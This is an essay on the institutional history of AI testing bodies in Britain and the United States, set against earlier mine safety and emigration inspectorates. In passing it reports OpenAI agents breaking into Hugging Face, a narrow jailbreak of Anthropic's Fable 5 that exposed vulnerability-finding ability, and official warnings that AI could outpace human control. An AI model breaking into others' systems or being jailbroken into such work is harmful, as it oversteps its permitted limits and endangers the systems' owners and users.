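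Britain does not fit well with the forecast that capacity leads to licensing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* had argued that if the government chose a narrow first bill, the bill should aim to build regulatory capacity and scientific understanding. Britain built a good deal of both at AISI without a bill, and after three years it still had no law on frontier models. AISI's success may have made a law look less urgent. In May 2026 the minister who praised its access to every frontier company said only that the government would keep possible changes to a cybersecurity bill under review. But ministers also wanted growth and good relations with Washington, and those aims could have delayed a bill even if AISI had never existed.

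By early September Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer and given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a letter to another committee chairman on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

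### The October clause

On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He said AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, would have a significant part in shaping technical standards, but he did not compare its powers with the inspectors'. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, which would still leave the decision to them.

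Within days the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Politicians could then impose sanctions on companies that did not comply. Smith opposed the clause, partly because the government had introduced it so late that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it properly.

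As described, the clause would add compelled testing to a cybersecurity law. Developers could be sanctioned for refusing to cooperate, but they would not need permission to release a model. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. This is a strange trigger for testing before release, because the model that brings the developer under the law is already in use, though officials could presumably then ask to test the next one. The government would hold the powers, so AISI might supply the testers while ministers took responsibility for the sanctions.

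Smith's larger objection is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk deterring developers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain relative to the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction. Britain had no compulsory testing of frontier models, so such testing did not cause the British delays. But the figures show that developers sometimes delay or withhold releases in a market of Britain's size, and a British veto would give them another reason to do so. AISI's leaders could oppose a veto for that reason, even if they had no concern for their own autonomy.

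### What the committee recommended

The clause had not given AISI any power over developers when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published at the same time by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the fullest official criticism so far of Britain's arrangements for AI safety. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, independent checks on safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers can't dismiss the report as opposition politics.

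The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The members wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". A right of access would address the first problem and a reporting duty the second. Only some power to stop a release, or to punish a reckless one afterwards, would address the third, where a company disagrees with AISI and releases its model anyway.

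The report stops short of saying that AISI should hold that power. Decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers advising. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and recruitment that AISI has depended on. It may be hard to achieve all of this at once, because a developer that knows a test could lead to a ban may hand over only what the law requires.

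A power to stop releases would also have limits. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction, and no government can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a developer has published them. The committee treats such irreversible releases as a separate gap.

### What AISI's leaders can say in public

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared at the October hearing with the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant. Under guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, British civil servants speak to committees on behalf of ministers and should not offer personal views on policy. De Zoete could not easily have asked for a veto that the government had not decided to give him, so silence on the subject does not prove that AISI's leaders are content with their current powers. Ten days after the hearing, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's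 AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

Scientific warnings give officials more freedom. On 29 November de Zoete and his co-director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that current AI safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Downing Street published the letter the next day, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records.

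In Carpenter's terms, the letter used AISI's scientific reputation to get the attention of the most important person in government. What came of that attention is less clear. Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* on 1 December that Burnham had set out four principles, including human control and independent verification, but had not committed to new AI laws.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

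The main practical argument for separating testing from the power to stop a release is that people speak more openly to someone who can't punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many were wary of telling the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976. An AI engineer may likewise describe a model's weaknesses more freely to AISI than to an official who could ban the model based on the conversation.

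Separating testing from the power to stop a release can also protect the science. An authority that has licensed a model has an incentive to doubt later evidence that the model is dangerous. Evaluators who expect a developer's lawyers to question them may choose tests with clear results over more revealing ones that are harder to defend. Scientists also have no special standing to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful product.

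ControlAI, a campaign group, has instead proposed making the American testing body a permanent, independent agency outside the Commerce Department, with authority to regulate developers and enforce safety standards. The people who discovered a danger could then act on it without first convincing another office.

A tester that is separate from the regulator will also be tempted to settle what it can in private and pass on only the worst cases. If AISI pressed a regulator to act against a developer, the developer might share less with AISI next time, while the regulator would get the credit. A regulator with few experts of its own may not notice that it isn't hearing about the other cases.

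But some separate bodies press for enforcement. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but can't make rules or fine anyone. It publishes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer in writing within 90 days. For decades the board has publicly criticised regulators for doing too little. Its investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage, so they keep their access even if they anger the airlines.

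Mandatory testing would give AI testers similar security. A right to publish, and a duty on ministers to reply, would strengthen their position. AISI already publishes a lot but has no right of access. If it had one, it could probably press for enforcement without taking on that role itself.

CAISI is in a weaker position on both counts, and its formal role ties it more closely to the companies. CAISSI, as it now calls itself, is a research unit that reports to the director of NIST, the standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has designated it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Its job therefore includes maintaining good relations with companies, which a veto would make much harder. It also says it has built "a reputation for technical excellence", which is almost the only kind of influence a body with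 no powers can have. That reputation had not led to growth by the end of September, when all six of its teams said they were not hiring.

Transformer doubted in July that even funding equal to AISI's would give CAISI the authority to do everything already expected of it. The administration was then considering a regulator to vet AI models, but not one based on CAISI. According to Claims Journal (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an independent body, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, that would take advice from industry and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under that plan, it would hardly have mattered whether CAISI's leaders wanted a veto, because a new organisation would have vetted the models.

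## How the US testing centre was redirected, 2023 to 2026

CAISI's leaders could do little about plans like Bessent's. No act of Congress had created their office, so the officials above them needed no one else's consent when they renamed it, replaced its director and gave new testing work to other agencies between 2025 and late 2026.

### Predicting how an institution will change

In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen try to predict when to expect layering, drift, conversion or displacement. Their predictions depend on whether defenders of the existing rule can veto a change to it, and whether the people who apply the rule have much discretion over what it means in practice.

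| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can veto change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot veto change** | Displacement | Conversion (the US testing centre) |

How a new government can change a rule it dislikes depends on whether the rule's defenders can block repeal and how precisely the rule is worded. If the defenders can block repeal, the government can do little more than add another rule beside a precise one, but officials can leave a loosely worded rule in place and neglect to adapt it as the world changes. If the defenders are weak, the government has to remove a precise rule before anything changes, but it can keep a loose one and use it for something else, which is easier than starting again.

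The US centre belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, where the scheme predicts conversion. Its defenders could write letters, but they had no vote on its future. Its tasks were also broad, as no rule specified which models to test, which dangers to test for, or what to do with the results.

This placement is easy in hindsight, so the match with the history is a weak test of the scheme. The mechanism doesn't fit perfectly either. Much of the writing on gradual change describes change from below, as people who work with a rule slowly bend it. Giovanni Capoccia replied that those in charge can often channel, delay or prevent such change, partly because they may control the timing of reform. At the US centre the changes came from above, and the administration chose the timing of nearly all of them.

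### From safety to innovation

President Joe Biden's government announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed within NIST, in November 2023, two days after Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute worked to understand and define the risks of AI and offered guidance on reducing them. Its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed in August 2024.

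Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute stayed open, and for a few months it was unclear what the new administration wanted from it. On 3 June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the institute into CAISI. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

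CAISI would still test models for dangerous capabilities, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden flaws in foreign ones. An office that might have become the basis for a licensing authority would now also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

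Some observers saw more continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name, and credited support from both parties and industry. This is compatible with conversion, because the administration kept the testing but changed its purpose. It probably kept the office open because the office's skills and agreements with developers were useful for the administration's own purposes.

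### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, and people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead.

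The administration's dispute with Anthropic was well known by then. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). If Burns did lose the post because of that dispute, it is a discouraging precedent for a testing body, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models without having worked for one of the companies that make them.

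The White House's involvement went beyond the choice of director. Reuters, summarising a report in The Information, wrote in October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. By that account, the invitation came at about the time Burns was removed, long before the public learned of the invitation.

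CAISI's coverage of the industry was widest under Fall, who called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI. Three agreements in May 2026, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, brought the number of cooperating developers to five. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. Those agreements therefore did not give the office the stability they might have when the government changed.

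### The June order

A month later, Trump's executive order on frontier models gave the main testing work to other agencies. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other partners. The signed order allows 30 days, though some industry officials wanted 14. The draft also named the director of NIST directly in the chain of consultation, and the signed order adds the commerce secretary above the director.

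Sacks's success suggests that the scheme's first question needs a broader answer in this case, because an executive order can depend on who speaks to the president last. Sacks was no longer AI adviser and had no formal veto, but he could apparently reach the president in time to stop a signing. CAISI's defenders had no comparable access.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won only a delay, because the signed order was practically the same document. He also noted that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. One reason for that fear, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, is that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft appeared.

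The order gives joint responsibility for building the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. The benchmark measures cyberattack ability, the NSA knows a great deal about this that it can't share, and Lutnick had given CAISI the job of leading unclassified evaluations. But the Brennan Center points out that CISA, one of the chosen agencies, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. It also doubts that the Treasury, another chosen agency, has the expertise to lead on AI, although it knows about threats to banks. By contrast, CAISI and its predecessor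 had been testing frontier models for well over a year.

Section 3(c) of the order stops officials from using the order's section on frontier models as a basis for licensing. It is often read as a promise that there will be no licensing, but it doesn't limit powers that officials have from other sources, and Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to federal departments. The Commerce Department had such authority under export control law and used it ten days later.

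### Blocking a model through export law

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules require a licence to send certain technology abroad, and can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore applied to foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own employees, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, so American users lost access too.

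A company's warning seems to have prompted this. The Brennan Center wrote that another firm had apparently told the department of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls. In Axios' view, the letter effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers.

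CAISI had tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Sacks, Bessent, Lutnick, several business leaders and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Fall held technical meetings with the company and officials only after the decision.

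According to Fudan University, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the ability it exposed was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A testing body could have checked the claim about GPT-5.5 by giving it and Fable 5 the same tasks. If GPT-5.5 did equally well, restricting Fable 5 alone would have done little for security. There is no public evidence that anyone asked CAISI to make the comparison before the order went out, or that the result would have changed the order. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon led some people to suspect another motive for the order, which the administration's allies denied.

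OpenAI next gave GPT-5.6 a limited release, as the government had asked, and launched it more widely on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in both the delay and the later approval. On 21 July Google announced that it, too, had let the government see a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Sharing the model was formally voluntary, but by then every developer had seen what could happen to a model that worried the administration.

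In June, the federal government used an old statute and a phone call, or something similar, to take one frontier model off the market and get another held back. It needed no new law, whereas under both forecasts about testing and licensing, any power to block releases would come from Congress, probably through the testing body.

### The framework and the second resignation

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to read the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them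 to everyone".

Companies saw more at a White House meeting the next day, and some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase was clearly defined. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. The government will keep the model in a highly secure environment during the review, and the developer's employees may have only limited access.

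The secret reviews appear to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would exclude the Chinese models that worry Washington most, which are the subject of most of CAISI's recent published work. If the reports are right, CAISI's public evaluations and the secret reviews cover largely different developers. Experience from the secret reviews would then be more relevant to a future authority that licenses American companies, whichever institution ends up holding that experience.

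Nolan reports that an assortment of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews. This arrangement could delay a release, but it would be unlikely to build much expertise, because the officials have other jobs, will leave at different times, and don't have to keep files in order for their successors. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called it a "de facto licensing regime". It would have some of the drawbacks of licensing, but little of the staff or written precedent that would make it easier to turn into a lawful licensing regime.

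Fall resigned that summer, three months after taking over. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment was temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in early November.

### Super intelligence

By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the term to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. CAISI had no founding statute, so no law fixed its name and officials could change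 it without legislation.

The other change that month was more important. Reuters reported that a White House official had told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to the White House. The three senior officials the administration planned to transfer would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to answer informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who would not be named, so the details are uncertain.

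Critics quoted in the story feared that political superiors could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because a president who pays attention to test results is more likely to act on them but also has more reason to care what they show. The centre's public reports on American models had already been halted, so it had few ways to show that nobody had interfered.

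### What kind of change was it?

| Episode | Kind of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Biden government founds the AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Layering | It added a new unit to NIST, whose other work went on as before |
| Lutnick turns it into CAISI, June 2025 | Conversion | The office kept testing models but got new purposes |
| Fall replaces Burns, April 2026 | None | The director changed but the tasks did not |
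| Agreements with three more developers, May 2026 | Layering | They extended the existing system to more companies |
| Executive order in June 2026 and framework in August | Layering | They set up a second testing process beside CAISI's |
| Restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | None at CAISI; conversion of export controls | Officials used an export power to take a commercial product off the market |
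| Delay of GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | None | A company agreed to a request, and no rule changed |
| Fall resigns, summer 2026 | None | An acting director took over the same tasks |
| CAISI becomes CAISSI, autumn 2026 | None | The new name followed a change in official vocabulary |
| Staff answer informally to the White House, autumn 2026 | Probably conversion | The centre stays in NIST on paper, but other people direct its work |

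Several of these labels are debatable. The renegotiation of the 2024 agreements could count as a small conversion, for example, but the terms are secret. If the White House keeps the three senior officials and lets the rest of the centre decline, the last row will look more like the start of displacement.

The table leaves out drift because it was not an event. In 2025 Lutnick wrote that CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations, which then made up most government testing of frontier models. Once a classified benchmark was used to decide which models mattered, CAISI's share of the work shrank, even though its assignment had not changed. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift mainly where defenders of the status quo can veto change. In this case it was a side effect of layering, which suggests that the four kinds of change are less separate in practice than in the table.

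### What a statute would have changed

An act of Congress would move the centre into the top row of Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, because the administration would need Congress's agreement to change the centre's legal duties. The act could list the risks the centre must test for, set qualifications for its director and require it to publish. Lutnick could not have dropped such duties in a press release. By the autumn, the bill to write CAISI into law had passed only a committee.

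The top row also has risks, because a government that can't rewrite an agency's duties can still leave it without the staff to carry them out. CISA has had a founding statute since 2018 but still lost a third of its staff, so the statute seems to have protected its duties better than its people. CAISI had no statute, yet it kept some of the best technical people in Washington at least until July 2026, when Transformer found it still testing and researching much as it had under Biden. Several of those people had left by November.

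The lack of a statute also does not explain why the administration wanted to redirect the centre. Britain's AISI has no founding statute either, and the British government also changed its name and remit in 2025, yet AISI gained money and influence. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in 2025. British ministers let the institute go on publishing as they brought it closer to power, whereas the White House had stopped most of CAISI's reports before it brought the centre's officials closer.

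A testing body without a statute depends on what its superiors want from it, and that can change in a week. This weakens the forecast that testing leads to licensing, which depends on the body keeping its purpose for several years while legislators come to accept licensing. The American centre kept enough of its skills to be useful to a future authority, but Lutnick changed its purpose after about a year and a half.

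### Did the centre's work matter anyway?

On a more favourable reading, CAISI may have helped persuade officials that frontier models are dangerous, then lost control of the response because more powerful agencies wanted to lead it. Its sidelining would then be a sign of success, because the president's closest advisers had come to regard a problem raised by a small research office as their own.

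Some evidence suggests that CAISI's earlier work influenced the White House's AI framework. Under the June order, the government asks developers for access to unreleased models, which CAISI's agreements had made fairly normal since 2024. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Transformer mentions reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Senator Budd (2026) wrote in June that CAISI's experts had become a trusted resource for the leading developers, and argued that they and the NSA should work together. The White House also moved three of the centre's officials, which suggests it thought they had something to offer.

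But officials in Washington would probably have been alarmed in the spring of 2026 even if CAISI had not existed. The Brennan Center names the release of Mythos as part of the motive for the order, and Anthropic had advertised that model's ability to find security flaws. Bessent was worried about the banks, and Amazon had complained about a competitor's product.

The favourable reading is therefore more convincing about procedure than about motive. By 2026, officials who wanted to see a model before release could copy an existing practice, and developers already knew what the request involved. This supports a modest version of the claim that testing builds capacity for later rules. It is much harder to tell whether CAISI's findings changed anyone's mind, because most of them are secret and outsiders cannot distinguish a secret report that was influential from one that was ignored. Fall could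 clear up part of this by telling a congressional committee what CAISI had reported about Fable 5 before 12 June and who had read it.

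## Earlier inspectorates that began without power to stop anything

In 1932 the safety division of the US Bureau of Mines wrote 204 confidential reports on mines and other workplaces. It gave 84 of them to the companies concerned and published none, according to Breslin (2010), in *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research*. Like CAISI, the bureau needed a company's permission to inspect, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had acted on its findings. By 1952 its inspectors could order miners out of a dangerous mine, and in 1969 Congress made fines mandatory for every violation they found.

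Investigators that started without a veto have developed in different ways, so AI testing bodies may not become licensing bodies. British emigration officers gained the power to decide whether a ship could sail. A new commission absorbed the US Bureau of Corporations after 11 years. The US National Transportation Safety Board still only gives advice after 59 years.

### A bureau for research only

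In the decade before 1910, coal mining killed more than 2,000 Americans a year, according to the *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation* by MSHA, today's mine safety regulator. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 people, and less than two weeks later another killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania. A fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 in 1909. In *The Cherry Mine Disaster of 1909*, Aldrich (1997) attributes the creation of the Bureau of Mines to these three disasters together.

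William Graebner's *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* traces the federal reform movement to a few officials who already cared about mine safety before the 1907 explosions. The Geological Survey had been testing coal since 1904, and it began research on explosions in 1908. When the U.S. Congress (1910) created the Bureau of Mines, it transferred the survey's staff and equipment for this work to the new bureau. The bureau was to investigate accidents and publish recommendations, but the act denied its employees "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines". A labour newspaper of the time, reprinted in Hellraisers Journal's *Congressman Wilson on Plan to Establish Bureau of Mines*, called it a "first tardy and hesitating step".

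The bureau seems to have been content with this. Its 1914 annual report set out a policy in which the federal government did the research, the states inspected the mines and the owners adopted improvements when they were practical. The bureau trained over 50,000 miners in first aid, rescue and firefighting in its first year. It also set off coal-dust explosions in its experimental mine near Pittsburgh, and by 1922 it had confirmed that spreading powdered rock over the coal dust could help prevent them.

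Few owners took the advice. In 1940 only 9% of underground soft-coal mines used rock dust, though these were mostly large mines and produced 56% of the coal. Edward Wieck, a miner for 25 years, estimated in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* that only a tenth of the mines that claimed to use rock dust used enough of it. Graebner concludes that the early bureau had little effect. Breslin gives it more credit, particularly for safer explosives, but he worked for the agency that took over the bureau's research.

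### A right of entry

Major coal-mine accidents killed 326 people in 1928, and no federal mine safety law followed. By 1938 the miners' union, the United Mine Workers, had won higher wages and shorter hours, and it turned to safety. Its bill for federal inspection passed the Senate in January 1940 but stalled in the House. Coal companies, several governors, and the heads of state mining departments opposed the bill, arguing that it would intrude on states' rights and duplicate the good work of state inspectors.

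Six disasters that year killed 277 miners. The bureau warned that the industry risked "a national, even a world-wide, scandal". In January 1941 a West Virginia congressman who had opposed the bill introduced it himself after an explosion in his district. News of another explosion reached the House while members were debating. Wieck wrote that miners' deaths had always been the most powerful influence in getting mining laws passed.

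The 1941 act let federal inspectors enter any coal mine and required the bureau to make their findings public, but owners could ignore them. This arrangement is about as close as the older inspectorates come to compelled testing. Breslin reports that mining companies followed about 35% of the inspectors' recommendations in the first four and a half years.

The bureau was also short of inspectors. It thought 250 would be enough but asked for 107, because the government's budget office objected to more. By 1946 it had 157.

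### Centralia, 1947

Driscoll Scanlan, an Illinois state inspector, had pressed for years to have the Centralia No. 5 mine rock-dusted. In 1946, miners there wrote to the governor asking him to "please save our lives" by making the state mining department enforce the law, the Illinois Times recounts. That November, a federal inspector reported that the mine had too much coal dust and no rock dust, according to the union president's testimony in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*. Federal and state agencies both recommended improvements again a week before the explosion of March 25, 1947, according to a newspaper report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*.

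On 25 March 1947 the dust exploded and killed 111 miners. The federal government had seized the country's soft-coal mines during a strike the year before and was nominally running this one, which its own inspector had warned it about.

Illinois inspectors already had the power to close unsafe mines, so Centralia is a less simple case for giving inspectors a veto than it looks. Scanlan charged that the director of the state mining department had forbidden them to use that power, and the director resigned within days, as the Evening Star's *U.S. Mines Director Resigns* (1947) reported. If Scanlan was right, the inspectors needed protection from their superiors as well as the power to close mines.

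Congress responded with a safety code that federal inspectors could not enforce. They could only notify the owner and the state of a violation, and the code expired after a year, according to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. According to *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2015), 17 of the 26 coal-mining states reported back fully, two reported partially and seven did not report at all.

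### Closure orders, then fines

On December 21, 1951, an explosion killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois. Investigators blamed it partly on poor rock-dusting. The following year Congress made rock-dusting compulsory and let federal inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. Owners faced penalties if they defied an order or kept an inspector out, but not for breaking the safety rules. Mines with fewer than 15 employees were exempt.

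Congress also limited the act to the causes of major disasters. It left to the states the hazards behind some 90% of deaths, such as roof falls that killed one or two men at a time, according to *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*. Coal company lobbying seriously weakened each attempt at a stronger law, according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*. Even so, after three decades of free advice, more than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time in the act's first year.

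The best evidence on what enforcement added comes from 1969, when John O'Leary, the bureau's director, told Congress that inspectors got almost complete compliance with the binding rules. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *House Report No. 91-563* (1969) records that compliance was much worse with an advisory code that inspectors also checked.

| Mines | Compliance with the advisory code |
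|---|---|
| Some mines owned by steel companies | Up to 90% |
| Large mines, on average | About 65% |
| Small mines, in the better of two states O'Leary cited | 33% |
| Small mines, in the worse of the two | 7% |

O'Leary was asking for more power, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. The binding rules may also have been easier to follow. But the death rates fit his account. The interior secretary told the same committee that the death rate from major disasters, which the binding rules covered, had fallen by about half since 1952. The overall death rate had not improved since 1947.

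On 20 November 1968 an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia. President Lyndon Johnson had proposed a stronger law two months earlier, and O'Leary now asked for broader authority. Coal companies resisted, and so did the leaders of the miners' union. Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman, recalls in *The Development of the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (1975) that the union leaders told him to work for a modest safety bill and forget about miners' health. A strike over black lung (a disease caused by coal dust) and a challenge to the union's president pushed the leaders to change their position. The Nixon administration fought to weaken the bill and threatened a veto, but President Nixon signed it on 30 December 1969. Hechler campaigned for the act and is not neutral about its opponents.

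The act required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and fines for every violation. The bureau had 327 coal mine inspectors in March 1970 and 1,000 by mid-1971. The government had refused to pay for 250 inspectors when they could only advise, so in this case the bureau gained its enforcement power before most of its staff.

Enforcement was still poor at first. Hechler reports that the White House dismissed O'Leary in February 1970. That summer the bureau was making about 20 spot inspections a week, although about 200 especially dangerous mines were each supposed to get one every week. The government collected only about a quarter of a potential $48 million in fines. Coal-mine deaths rose from 203 in 1969 to 255 in 1970, then fell to 132 in 1973.

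In 1973 the interior secretary moved enforcement, along with about half the Bureau of Mines' staff and facilities, into a new agency because promoting mining and policing it could conflict. A 1977 law moved that agency to the Labor Department, where it became the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The bureau went back to research and closed in 1996.

### The officers on the quay

In the early nineteenth century, poor emigrants from Britain and Ireland crossed the Atlantic in crowded cargo ships. From 1803 Parliament passed a series of Passenger Acts that limited the number of people on board and set minimum supplies of food and water. Customs officials were supposed to enforce the Acts but had other work to do. In 1833 the government posted a naval lieutenant to Liverpool as an emigration officer, and it soon sent others to more ports. At first these officers had no statutory powers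 and relied on persuasion and the help of customs officials. By 1855 no emigrant ship could leave port without an emigration officer's certificate that it had met the rules, which amounted to a licence for each voyage.

The historian Oliver MacDonagh thought the emigration officers had helped bring this about. MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, built a general model of how such regulation grows:

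1. A scandal reveals suffering that the public finds intolerable, and Parliament forbids it in a law weakened by compromise.
2. The law fails, so the government appoints officers to enforce it.
3. The officers find out why it fails. They ask for stronger laws and for a central office to collect their reports and direct them.
4. The officers and the central office stop expecting one final law to solve the problem. They treat their work as a continual search for loopholes.
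5. They ask for discretion to make rules themselves, and they gather evidence more systematically.

The model depends on what officers learn from daily work. A minister in London might think that a limit on passengers had solved overcrowding, while the officer on the quay knew that captains took on more people after the inspection. Ministers had few other sources of information, so they tended to draft the next law from the officers' complaints. In 1840 the government set up a central emigration commission, which collected the officers' reports. Shipowners and passenger brokers objected that stricter rules raised fares, and some officials also worried that higher fares would prevent the poorest people from emigrating.

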